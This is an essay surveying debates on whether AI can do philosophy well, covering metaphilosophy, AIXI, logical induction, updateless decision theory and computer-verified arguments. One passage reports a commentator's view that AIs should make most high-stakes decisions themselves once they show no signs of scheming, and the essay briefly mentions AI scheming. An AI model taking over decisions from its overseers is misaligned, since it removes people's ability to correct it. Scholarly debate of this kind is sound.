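Carlsmith mostly hopes for AIs that reason as humans would want, while Bentham's Bulldog hopes for AIs that find the truth. He puts the odds at about 60% that people could, in principle, build AIs able to find the correct answers to important moral questions. That figure doesn't cover whether or when anyone will build them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that if such AIs are possible, there is an 80% chance that someone builds them, an 80% chance that they do so before any irreversible decision, and an 80% chance that people then act on the answers. Combined with his 60%, this gives about a 31% chance that everything goes well. He also makes the more modest claim, independent of the 60%, that even AIs that miss the right answers will probably come closer to them than humans do.

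One reason for his optimism is that philosophers need few experiments. Once there are huge numbers of capable AIs, physical experiments may slow down the natural sciences, while philosophy can proceed as fast as the AIs can think. He acknowledges that this affects how quickly AIs will make progress, not whether they will be any good at philosophy. Without experiments, it could also be hard to tell from outside whether AIs are quickly making progress or quickly accumulating mistakes. Stefan Torges's November 2026 Forethought post on how long humanity should reflect is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If people have to live with a moral view for a while before they can tell whether they accept it, faster argument won't save all of that time.

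He also expects advanced AIs to do an enormous amount of intellectual work, some of which could go into designing better schemes for AI philosophy. People's failure to find a reliable scheme so far would then be only weak evidence that none exists. Dai drew the opposite lesson from a similar failure, arguing that a long, unsuccessful search suggests a problem is hard. But a few people searching for a few years is a small search compared with what millions of AIs could do.

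Finally, Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans already know many things they can't verify. For example, he knows that a leprechaun didn't appear in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanish, and that the universe is billions of years old and didn't begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they still acquired some philosophical ability. Developers will aim at something much closer to philosophical competence, so he expects AIs to acquire more of it.

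One objection is that humans may have insight into morality only because moral truths depend on human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this wouldn't explain knowledge about God or the nature of time. He adds that if moral truths did depend on attitudes, AIs would find moral questions easier, because they could find out what people would care about in various circumstances. Another objection is that an AI might have to feel pain to understand why pain is bad. He answers that models trained on human writing already agree that pointless agony is bad, and that if this isn't enough, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. But people would then need to know which AIs are conscious, which is one of the questions they hoped to leave to AI.

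### Wrong starting points and untested schemes

Bentham's Bulldog also points out that better reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more coherent. One AI might start with totalist intuitions and another with critical-level ones. Even if each removed every inconsistency from its views, they would still recommend very different futures. Greater intelligence might only make each better at defending its position.

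He replies that humans must have more than coherence to go on, since the theory that the universe is five minutes old is coherent and people still know that it is false. A superintelligence might also begin with better intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and an AI might not. This is a fair reply, but almost everyone agrees about the age of the universe, and the hard questions are the ones on which competent people disagree. One of these is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. He is sure that the answer is one third, while others are just as sure that it is one half. If an AI answered one third,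 he would take that as a sign of philosophical competence, though they would consider it a mistake. He accepts that superintelligence may or may not bring exceptional philosophical ability with it.

He also concedes that choosing a scheme for AI philosophy may itself require philosophical judgement. One scheme might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might rely on general principles. If they give different answers about whether to create billions of barely happy digital minds, people need a philosophical view of their own to choose between them. Even reflective equilibrium is disputed. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned against building it into the definition of the philosophy that AIs should do, and cited several philosophers who criticize it.

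Bentham's Bulldog would use several very different methods, including some in which AIs judge other AIs, and trust the results where they agree. But if all the AIs had learned from the same books, they might agree because they shared blind spots. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubted that AIs could evaluate one another's philosophy as well as the plan requires. They also discussed the danger that developers will reject any moral conclusion that seems weird to humans, and so lock in something mediocre.

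Carlsmith's approach suggests a better reply, which is that people may not need a scheme they can prove correct if they can notice and undo its mistakes later. This works best while humans keep control of important decisions, but Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think they should. He expects people would often ignore correct moral advice from an AI, as they ignore philosophers now, so he wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions themselves. He would first require strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, a record of good decisions on lower-stakes matters, and a willingness to change their values in response to new evidence. He would also want to know that they are good at philosophy, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at it than the best humans.

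## The case that the research is too vague or comes too early

A person can share Wei Dai's worries about AI and philosophy and still doubt that research on metaphilosophy would help. Connor Leahy, who was then running the AI safety company Conjecture, took this view in a comment under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He cares about the subject and wishes he could justify working on it full time. He gave some practical reasons for not doing so, such as the subject's oddness and lack of institutions, but his main objections are to the research itself.

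### A category that contains everything

In Leahy's view, anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up at metaphilosophy by definition. He sees this as a warning, because people who use a category large enough to contain everything are usually confused. Dai had noticed something similar, but he was puzzled that so few people had ended up there.

Another commenter compared this with arguments about the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the world is running on a computer. The most general version fits any observation, so it gives no reason to expect one thing over another. More specific versions need evidence. Similarly, someone could point to the whole of philosophy to argue that metaphilosophy matters, then do a small project that has little bearing on most of philosophy.

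Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, doubts that philosophy is a natural category. Like Dai, she thinks it consists of the areas where people haven't agreed on clear criteria of success, but she adds that areas may lack such criteria partly by coincidence. Questions about consciousness and about rational choice might then have little else in common, and a general theory of how to answer them would have little to describe. She would rather start from a theory of agents.

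Dai's list of tasks includes finding out whether anything unites philosophical problems, so he hasn't assumed the answer. Some theories of metaphilosophy are specific enough to test. One commenter described the theory that philosophy is conceptual analysis, in which people test definitions against imagined cases, as in Carlsmith's example of the stopped clock. The commenter thought this theory worked well for questions like "What is knowledge?" but less clearly for "Why does anything exist?" A researcher could try the theory on more questions to see how far it extends. Leahy's objection is therefore stronger against metaphilosophy as a single field than against particular questions within it.

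### Reasoning without feedback

Leahy also thinks that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking the steps against reality. If each step in an argument has an independent 95% chance of being sound, a 20-step argument has only about a 36% chance of being sound throughout. Regular checks would catch a bad step before anyone built on it. Leahy fears that metaphilosophy will absorb clever young people until they run out of funding.

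Leahy expected to clear up more of his philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. Dai found this hard to make sense of, and asked which philosophical questions it would clarify and who had succeeded this way before. Leahy thought the more natural question was what people can make progress on *without* constant feedback. Physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to test their ideas, and he thinks people who want to understand philosophy will probably have to do something equally demanding, such as creating institutions. He said that raising money, debating people and making friends and enemies had taught him more about practical decisions and his own values than reading could have in the same time.

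This is plausible, but it doesn't really answer Dai. The closest Leahy came to naming a question was "Why do people do things?", which he called empirical. A founder who fails to raise money can learn from it that investors didn't believe her, but not whether an AI can suffer. Leahy also suggested that someone who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to persuade billionaires to support them. But bad arguments can persuade billionaires too, and Dai wants metaphilosophy partly as a defence against such arguments.

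Another commenter gave a more detailed account of how feedback might reach philosophy. On this account, people learn rules of thumb in areas where they can see the results, then apply them to abstract questions, where the rules sometimes work. Dai replied that this didn't fit his experience. The only such rule he could think of was that computer science is cool and worth applying to philosophical problems, which is too coarse to explain detailed reasoning or to make an AI good at it.

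The commenter then offered the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. He spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. The idea comes from real betting, and philosophers use it to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. An older example is Socrates' use of analogy, as in the argument that strength and health are much the same in men and women, so perhaps virtue is too.

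The commenter admitted that analogies like this easily go wrong. He concluded that people make bigger errors the further they move from rules they have tested, so philosophy that goes far beyond those rules is inherently risky. This calls for caution, but it also suggests a fairly concrete project. Researchers could take the rules of argument philosophers rely on, find out where people have tested each one, and look for the conditions under which it fails.

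### If there is no correct method

Leahy finds it plausible that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as he thinks there are no right preferences. People may be making things up from their prior assumptions and surroundings. He doesn't rule out something deeper, since mathematicians who defined computation in very different ways found their definitions equivalent. Dai has also considered the possibility and wishes more people would study it.

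But one commenter thought that the lack of a correct method would give people *more* reason to work on metaphilosophy. A capable AI might find a correct method without human help if one exists, but if none exists, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand questions over to systems smarter than themselves. The commenter didn't think mainstream alignment work was dealing with this. Leahy called this "not an unreasonable position". He thought the best way to make such a choice would be to improve global coordination, and that people first needed to gain time for that.

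The argument supports a narrower programme than Dai's. Even if people have to choose between ways of reasoning themselves, AI systems could help them see what each one leads to. Researchers working on that choice would study what different groups endorse and how they might agree, without needing a universal method.

Lukas Gloor, another commenter, suspected that Dai overestimates the difficulty of metaphilosophy because he confuses uncertainty with indecisiveness. A woman who has forgotten which key opens her door is uncertain, and she can find out by trying the keys. If she can't decide whether to live in the city or the country, she may already know all the relevant facts and still have to choose. Gloor thinks some disputes about philosophical method are like this second case. Some philosophers talk about objective reasons for action, while others, including Gloor, think that concept will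 always be obscure and want to ask only clear questions. In his view, these are incompatible ways of doing philosophy, and everyone has to choose one.

He added that almost all the prominent alignment researchers among effective altruists reason in the style he prefers. If they labelled the training data and also solved an ambitious version of alignment, he expected to be satisfied with the AI's philosophy. A philosopher who believes in objective reasons would not expect that. Gloor's distinction may well make the intellectual problem easier, but it leaves the political problem of whose choice an AI should follow.

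### A theory of how people should reason

The commenter jessicata questioned whether metaphilosophy needs its own theory. Philosophy is something people do, for reasons such as understanding one another or becoming famous, so jessicata suggested that a good enough theory of psychology and society would explain it. Similarly, programmers don't need a special kind of compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) to compile a compiler.

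Dai answered that he mainly wants to know how philosophical reasoning *should* work. Decision theorists similarly study how people should choose, which may differ from how they do. He wants an AI to improve on human philosophy, and he wants a theory convincing enough that many people would trust the AI's reasoning because of it. Describing how human philosophers reason wouldn't be enough, because he thinks they do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognize good philosophy.

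His evidence is that many professional philosophers are "two-boxers" in Newcomb's problem. In a standard version, a player can take a closed box or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very good predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win $11,000. But the closed box is already filled or empty when the player chooses, so taking both always gives the player $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

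Dai's argument that philosophers reason badly relies on his own disputed philosophical view that two-boxers are wrong. The commenter who described conceptual analysis suggested that two-boxers and one-boxers may each be right about a different question. Taking both boxes may be the most useful decision in the situation, while taking one may be what the most useful general decision procedure recommends. This would be a good example of philosophers making progress by clarifying a question, but a developer would still have to decide which of the two questions should guide an AI's decisions.

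In reply to Dai, jessicata proposed working out a general view of what people ought to do and applying it to philosophy. For example, if lying is wrong in general, it is wrong to lie about philosophy. She saw that this looks circular, since people need philosophy to develop such a view and the view to improve their philosophy. But she thought an early version of each could help build a better version of the other, much as programmers use an old compiler to build a new one. Kosoy also thinks people can proceed without a rigorous metaphilosophy, because anyone trying to solve metaphilosophy first would need some method for doing that. Her working standard is that a good answer seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection, though another commenter pointed out that people's intuitions differ.

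I find the compiler comparison only partly reassuring.

People usually notice a faulty compiler because the programs it compiles crash, but an early mistake in philosophy could pass into every later version undetected.

### How narrow the research should be

One commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* was wary of treating "metaphilosophy" as a real category before anyone had shown that it was one. He preferred to start with interesting questions and group them later. Another commenter looked for cases in which somebody became much less confused and turned an untestable question into a technical one. His example was the neuroscientist David Marr, who saw that people often tackle a problem at the wrong level of abstraction.

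A commenter, Domenic, advised Dai to show that the field has problems people can solve, as well as interesting ones. He compared it with the theoretical alignment research that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried to start. Those researchers mostly publish outside peer-reviewed journals, but they produce a steady stream of results, and others have joined them. Domenic thought that Dai could have gathered at least a small following if he had published regular progress reports between the ages of 35 and 45. This is sensible advice for anyone with progress to report, but Dai says he isn't making much on his own.

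In a July 2026 online discussion of Dai's concerns, one participant agreed that somebody should do metaphilosophy but wanted its aims to be far narrower than solving every problem or finding a perfect standard of truth. He thought people could use philosophy and politics to secure 80% or 90% of the future's value much more easily than all of it, because some moral disagreements will persist. He also worried that Dai might pose an unsolvable problem, then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with serious drawbacks, such as a pause in AI development.

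The other replied that people who narrow the question too early return to the strategies they hoped to avoid. For example, a researcher might start by asking how to tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones, then settle for measuring how often an AI agrees with professional philosophers. That is much easier to study, but she would be assuming that the professionals are right, which is part of what she wanted to find out.

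He also argued that a sensible portfolio of safety research should include some work on the possibility that everyone has the wrong approach. He asked whether the chance of success was really so low that even one full-time researcher would be too many. His opponent agreed about the portfolio but thought Forethought was already doing something like metaphilosophy in its work on AI strategy. He disagreed.

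Paying one researcher to check the whole field's assumptions costs little, but the same argument would support hiring a researcher for any neglected doubt about those assumptions, so it doesn't help a funder choose among those doubts. Asking for a narrower scope is more useful once the researcher has started, because she needs some way to notice if she isn't making progress.

The person who defended the research also dislikes the word "metaphilosophy". He thinks it encourages people to bring in clumsy ideas about philosophy, and that many have learned to avoid people who use it. The word also doesn't describe anything new, since Plato, Kant, Hegel and the pragmatists all did metaphilosophy. He suggested replacements such as "rigorous epistemology" and "taking responsibility", though he admitted that he hadn't tried very hard. A new name might make the work easier to explain, but "rigorous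 epistemology" is not much narrower.

### Incoherent, intractable or premature

If metaphilosophy is incoherent because philosophical questions have nothing important in common, nobody should fund a search for a general method. People could still study consciousness, bargaining and population ethics separately, using whatever methods suit each, but they could no longer hope that one advance would help with all three.

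If the problem is coherent but *intractable*, more researchers won't help much, and people will have to protect themselves in other ways. One commenter called the search for metaphilosophy a proven dead end, because very clever people had tried for a long time with little progress. Another feared that a satisfying solution would require understanding all of existence. He suggested building AIs that think in the same messy ways humans do, in the hope that they would sort out the mess as humans would.

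Dai thinks metaphilosophy has received much less attention than the study of values, so people know less about how hard it is. That makes an early investigation more informative. But if Plato and Kant count as having worked on it, the history of failure is longer than he suggests, although they weren't trying to build AI systems and had no computers to test a method on.

*Premature* work could succeed later but should wait for something else. Leahy's position is closest to this. He regards metaphilosophy, policy and institutional design as closely linked problems. He thinks people could make real progress on them with a few more years or decades, but must first avoid extinction.

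The best next step depends on why the work has to wait. If it needs a tool or theory that doesn't exist yet, researchers should build that first. But if it is only less urgent than preventing extinction, a few people could start on it now, though this would take time they might otherwise have spent on preventing extinction.

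## The case for formalizing philosophical reasoning

Some researchers think the missing theory is mathematical. If they could describe a reasoner precisely enough to prove theorems about it, they might settle questions about good reasoning that people have only argued about. The best-known model of this kind is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At every step, AIXI weights the programs that could have produced its observations, as in Solomonoff induction. It then calculates how much reward each plan would bring under each program, and starts on the plan with the highest weighted average reward.

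AIXI predicts and plans, but it doesn't evaluate whether this is a good way to reason. The post *Try to solve metaphilosophy*, which credits the idea largely to Dai, calls this a glaring gap. People ask what reasoning really is, and models like AIXI can't account for the human desire to come up with good models. The post suggests looking for a model that does philosophy as well as planning.

AIXI has a known flaw: it treats its environment as something separate that exchanges signals with it, so it can't represent its own computer as part of the world and might not recognize the harm in dropping an anvil on that computer. A researcher who notices this flaw can question the model, but AIXI can't, because its designers fixed the rule it reasons by. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* expected a sufficiently general AI to be quite good at philosophy, since clear concepts would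 help it pursue its goals. The commenter worried more about a narrower superintelligence with part of its reasoning hard-coded, which could have dangerous philosophical blind spots.

### Starting from a theory of agents

Vanessa Kosoy would start from a theory of agents, meaning a mathematical account of systems that hold beliefs, pursue goals and learn. Researchers could then use it to model agents that face philosophical questions, solving a special case of metaphilosophy with each model.

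In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking, which is roughly what AIXI can't do. In another, an agent learns to express its intuitive knowledge, perhaps about its own values, in a formal language. She regards this as translating from an opaque internal language into one that others can observe. She also hopes for theorems showing that learning systems tend to become agents of a particular type.

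The theory might even account for her working standard that answers should be intuitive, consistent and simple. Simplicity is the easiest part, since a model can give simpler hypotheses more weight. Intuition would be reasoning in the agent's core that the agent can't inspect. The agent may learn to use consistency to test hypotheses, though she is less sure about that.

Kosoy thinks academic philosophers lacked the right tools, not that they are exceptionally bad at their jobs. She thinks theoretical computer science now makes their problems tractable, but she expects simple answers only to general questions. For example, she expects a fairly simple account of what it means for anything to have preferences, but no simple theory of what humans want. Similarly, the laws by which continents form may be fairly simple even though the shape of Africa is complicated.

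A commenter objected that this reframing would remove everything that makes people care about the problems, leaving only uninteresting formal exercises. The commenter argued that anyone who adopts a formalism has in effect redefined the question so that the formalism gives the right answer, and also thinks that ethics has no correct answers for any method to find. Kosoy replied that such a sceptic can deny anything, even that two and two make four, and that making progress requires being open to an idea that persuades through its intuitive appeal and inner coherence. The commenter answered that hardly anyone disputes what happens to a dropped rock, whereas people live by conflicting moral views, and anyone designing a powerful technology will have to deal with those views.

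Kosoy's reply is weaker for ethics than for questions about belief and inference, where people share many intuitions that a definition can capture or miss. Another commenter pointed out that a theory of individual preferences doesn't explain when a society may put someone in jail. Murderers and people with unusual tastes in ice cream both have minority preferences, but only murderers belong in prison. Kosoy sets aside how societies negotiate their norms because she considers individual preferences more fundamental. This may be a sensible place to start, but an AI that serves many people will also need an answer to the social question.

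### Logical induction

Formal work has done best on mathematical uncertainty. Standard probability theory requires a rational person to be certain of everything that follows logically from what she already accepts. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that some distant digit of pi is a 7 breaks this rule, because the definition of pi already determines the digit. Yet 10% is a sensible estimate until somebody calculates the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a precise account of what makes such estimates reasonable.

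"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Every day a reliable but slow process proves a few more sentences, and the market sets new prices. Traders are programs that decide how much to buy or sell at those prices.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues count gains and losses under every assignment of true and false to sentences that the proofs haven't yet ruled out. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

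Suppose shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" keep selling for 30 cents, for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell one share, wait until the process has worked out the digit, and then sell the next. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, as seems to be the case, the trader takes in $300 over 1,000 sales and pays out about $100. Its profit keeps growing, while its risk stays limited because it never has more than one unsettled sale. A very simple program can do this, so the price can't stay at 30 cents in a market that meets the criterion. It has to settle near 10 cents unless traders can find a better pattern in the digits.

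The Dutch book argument requires a reasoner to avoid sure losses even from bets that nobody could find without knowing every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement by considering only bettors with limited computing power, so their version suits reasoners who can't work everything out.

The paper also gives an algorithm that produces such prices. It combines a growing number of traders, each with capped losses, into one large trader, then finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of the guarantees concern the long run. But the criterion implies that the prices converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. It also implies that the market comes to give high prices to whole families of theorems well before the process proves them, and that it accurately prices statements about its own prices.

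This comes close to the progress Dai hopes for. People had a confusing question about how to reason, and now they have a definition that others can criticize and build on. But the definition doesn't help them choose the concepts for stating a question. Someone has to pick a language and axioms before trading starts. Given axioms about digital minds, the market would estimate what follows from them, and a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formally written argument) could confirm a conclusion once somebody had a proof. Neither would help people decide whether the axioms describe suffering or something else by the same name. If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, the market still gives it a price, but two markets that both meet the criterion can price it differently forever.

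### Updateless decision theory

Dai's best-known contribution to decision theory, *updateless decision theory* (UDT), had more mixed results. Under most decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it observes and then chooses the best action. Under UDT, it follows the policy that looks best given the beliefs it had before observing anything, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation it might face.

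Dai began thinking along these lines because of puzzles such as Sleeping Beauty, in which a woman wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. According to *another attempt to explain udt*, she can act as if there were no fact about which day it is until she finds out.

Suppose that at each waking someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys at price *p*, she gains 1 − *p* after heads and loses *p* twice after tails. If she cares about her total winnings, this policy is worth ½(1 − *p*) − ½(2*p*) = ½ − 1½*p* before the experiment, so she should pay up to a third of a dollar. But if she cares about her average result per waking, she loses only *p* after tails. The policy is then worth ½(1 − *p*) − ½*p* = ½ − *p*, so she should pay up to half a dollar. The argument over whether her confidence in heads should be a third or a half seems to have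 become an argument about what she wants.

UDT also gives a clear answer to *counterfactual mugging*. In one version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid after tails. Once she has seen tails, paying gets her nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. UDT therefore recommends paying. It also handled Newcomb's problem and cooperation between identical agents, so in its early days it looked like a clear advance.

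By September 2023 Dai wasn't sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed seven problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly gave up decision theory for metaphilosophy. One is where preferences come from, if the dispute over Sleeping Beauty is really about preferences. Another is that UDT assumes agents don't care specially about themselves here and now, but humans seem to. A third is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code to work out how its decisions relate to those of similar agents, which humans can't do.

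Another problem involves the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two agents follow UDT and a third follows *causal decision theory*, which considers only what an action causes and recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A random pair of them plays once, and neither player knows which theory the other follows. With invented payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The causal agent always defects. A UDT agent meets the other UDT agent half the time, which gives these averages:

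| Choice of both UDT agents | Each UDT agent gets | The causal agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.5 | 5 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

The UDT agents do better by cooperating, and the causal agent does best. If the causal agent also adopted UDT, all three would cooperate and it would get only 3. Dai asked why UDT should count as an advance if a causal agent has good reason not to adopt it.

One commenter thought this was no more troubling than the fact that people benefit from cheating when everybody expects honesty. Kosoy compared it to playing chicken against a rock. Under any sane theory, the driver should swerve, so the rock gets the better result, but this doesn't count against the theory. Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, so the example doesn't pose the same puzzle. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, starts from the standard view that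 people are sometimes better off being irrational. For example, a blackmailer will avoid a man who would expose her however much it harmed him, even though exposing her would be irrational once she had made the threat. Formal models can show exactly how well each theory does in such cases, but philosophers still have to decide whether doing well is the right test of rationality.

Kosoy is more optimistic about Dai's list. She thinks the problems all reduce to two questions within infra-Bayesianism, her mathematical theory of agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. In a model she calls haggling, agents first demand the best outcome for themselves, then gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee an acceptable result. Three identical agents in Dai's game would all cooperate, but three that lower their demands at very different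 speeds might all defect. While explaining this to Dai, Kosoy realized that some of her earlier claims were wrong, including that the agents would always avoid wasteful outcomes, and corrected them. People seldom find their mistakes that quickly when they argue about rationality in ordinary language.

Her theory also has consequences she dislikes. Unless she can change part of the mathematics or limit where it applies, she may have to accept that experiences worse than death don't matter, and that if a person has several copies, only the best-off copy counts. Like the cook with her lobsters, she has to weigh an elegant principle against her moral intuitions, because no theorem can settle whether she should accept these consequences.

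Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. In his experience, an approach to a philosophical question can look a stone's throw from a solution, and then a bunch of new problems appear. (He admits that his scepticism about new ideas once backfired spectacularly, when he paid little attention to a message from the creator of Bitcoin.)

Martín Soto and a colleague tried to use logical inductors to extend UDT to mathematical facts, and ran into several of the problems on Dai's list. Suppose an agent has calculated that a digit of pi is even. To be updateless about this, it has to ask which policy would have been best if the digit might have been odd, but there is no consistent world in which it is odd. *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* discusses Soto's 2023 draft report on the subject, which explains why treating such worlds as real seems impossible. Dai pointed out that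 he had stated UDT's metaphysical assumptions explicitly in his first post about it.

The open problems also affect what developers should teach an AI. In an online discussion about Claude, one participant who favours this family of theories thought that telling the model to follow functional decision theory exactly would probably be dangerous. The participant preferred to explain what people want from a good decision theory and why it matters. The model could then use the formal work as guidance and still notice where that work fails.

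### A formal account of philosophy itself

Logical induction and UDT each deal with a particular question. In his prize-winning 2024 essay, *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis tried to formalize what philosophers do in general. He defines philosophical reasoning as deriving an *ontology*, a small set of concepts that people can use to describe everything in some domain and predict it fairly accurately. Chemists, for example, use the concepts of atoms, molecules and reactions. Earlier chemists used phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released. It failed as an ontology because metals gain weight when they burn, so its defenders had to give it negative mass in metals and positive mass in some other materials.

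For the mathematics, Ruthenis draws on John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Imagine 20 thermometers in a room. If one gives a high reading, the others probably do too. But for someone who already knows the room's temperature, one thermometer's reading reveals almost nothing more about the others. Let *L*₁ to *L*₂₀ be the readings and *H* the temperature. Then:

P(*L*ᵢ | *H* and all the other readings) ≈ P(*L*ᵢ | *H*)

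A good ontology consists of concepts that play the role of *H*. Once people have them, they can study the parts of a domain separately. Ruthenis thinks this is why solved problems leave philosophy, since specialists can then work on them without thinking about the world as a whole.

In Ruthenis's account, someone who works out the consequences of concepts they already have isn't doing philosophy, however hard the work is. An engineer who estimates how a reactor fault would affect nuclear policy is an example. To find new concepts, a person collects many concrete cases, tries dividing them up in different ways more or less at random, and keeps the concepts that make the parts independent. Ruthenis thinks people must also have shortcuts that narrow this search, because they sometimes succeed. He can't say what the shortcuts are, which is a large omission for a programmer who wants to build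 an AI philosopher.

He defines wisdom as the ability to predict what will happen if one relies on a certain way of thinking. For example, a woman with an early appointment decides at one in the morning to read one more chapter, which seems harmless, and keeps making the same decision until 6:40. A week later she faces the same choice, and the argument for one more chapter is as good as before, but she remembers what happened last time and goes to sleep.

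Ruthenis argues that a formal account of philosophical reasoning would let researchers measure whether philosophical projects succeed, teach the methods to many more people, and explain to funders what the work is for. He expects advanced AIs to become good philosophers in his sense anyway, because good concepts make planning easier. But an AI that obeys the surface meaning of its orders might still do great harm. If its owner told it to earn as much money as possible by any means, it would have no reason to ask whether a wiser owner would want that. Its designers would need some philosophical competence to see that they should build it differently.

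The judges gave Ruthenis's essay a prize but also criticized the version he first submitted, in comments included in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Linh Chi Nguyen felt he had stated many claims without arguing for them. The philosopher David Manley thought Ruthenis had described one characteristic thing philosophers do, but that other theorists do it too, as when physicists argue about whether strings belong in their ontology. Manley thinks a question belongs to the philosophy of physics when no evidence could settle it even in principle. If he is right, the proposal has a serious problem, because Ruthenis tests concepts by how well they predict, and that test can't choose between two philosophical views that predict the same observations.

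Manley also raised a technical problem, which is that the variables can't be independent if they are complete alternative descriptions of one tree, because each description rules out the others. For example, a tree with exactly 10,000 leaves can't also have exactly 10,001. This seems fixable, because in the published essay the variables can describe different trees. In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell made some progress on the underlying mathematics by giving conditions that guarantee that two agents who make the same predictions can translate concepts from one agent's model into the other's. Their result assumes that the agents are already predicting the same data.

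The choice of data is the weakest step in Ruthenis's proposal. He says how to pick the initial variables is an open question, and suggests searching for any set that has a useful *H*. That might work for gears and trees, but in ethics, by his own account, judgements about what *ought* to be enter through the choice of data, as when someone leaves out violent criminals in working out what values a society wants to strive for. He thinks the rest is purely descriptive. But moral philosophers spend much of their time arguing about whose interests and which intuitions should count. If designers left insects and digital minds out of the data, an AI could follow the rest of the procedure perfectly and never find out whether that was right.

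## Philosophical arguments checked by computer

Ruthenis can't yet say how to program the procedure he describes, but philosophers and logicians have used computers for two narrower parts of philosophical work. Some write arguments in formal logic and have a program check them. Others have programmed reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements about cases, to see what positions it reaches. Their results are fairly direct evidence of how much philosophy a machine can do by following rules.

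### Computational metaphysics

A *theorem prover* takes premises and a conclusion in logical notation and searches for a proof. A *model finder* looks for a small imaginary world in which a given set of sentences are all true. If it finds one for the premises, they are consistent. If it finds one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, the argument is invalid. Proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL let people write a proof themselves and use both kinds of program to help.

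Fitelson and Zalta used the theorem prover PROVER9 in *Steps Toward a Computational Metaphysics* (2006) to work on Zalta's theory of abstract objects, a set of axioms from which he derives results about things like Plato's Forms. PROVER9 accepts only first-order logic, which has symbols for "all" and "some" but none for "necessarily". To write that whatever is necessary is true, a user has to treat propositions and possible worlds as objects, mark one world as the actual one, and say that a proposition true at every world is true at the actual world. The result is harder to read than the original sentence.

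The project's website, *Computational Metaphysics*, describes how provers find proofs that Zalta would otherwise have to work out by hand, while model finders show that some claims don't follow from his axioms. The programs also helped expose an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that he and Francis Jeffry Pelletier had published in 2000. Checking arguments this way is useful for catching mistakes, but it doesn't give a reason to accept the axioms.

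### Anselm's premises

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, the greatest thing anyone can conceive, must exist, because otherwise people could conceive of something greater. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta put this into logic in 1991, using three premises:

1. Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
2. There is something conceivable such that nothing conceivable is greater.
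3. If the thing that fits this description doesn't exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

"There is" in the second premise covers merely conceivable things, so the premise doesn't assume that God exists.

When Oppenheimer and Zalta gave the argument to PROVER9, it found a proof that didn't use the first two premises. *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) presented the resulting one-premise version. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist. By premise 3, something conceivable is greater than it. In their logic, a simple statement about "the such-and-such" can be true only if exactly one thing fits the description. So something fits, and by the description nothing conceivable is greater than it, which contradicts the earlier step.

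Six years later, Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, explained that they had mistranslated the original argument. PROVER9 has no expression for "the such-and-such", so they had devised a substitute, and they had used one formula for two claims that their own logic kept apart. This made the proof too easy. With a more faithful translation, PROVER9 needs all three premises. Another philosopher, P. Garbacz, had noticed some of the mistakes in 2012. PROVER9 had correctly proved what they typed, so its output could not have revealed the errors.

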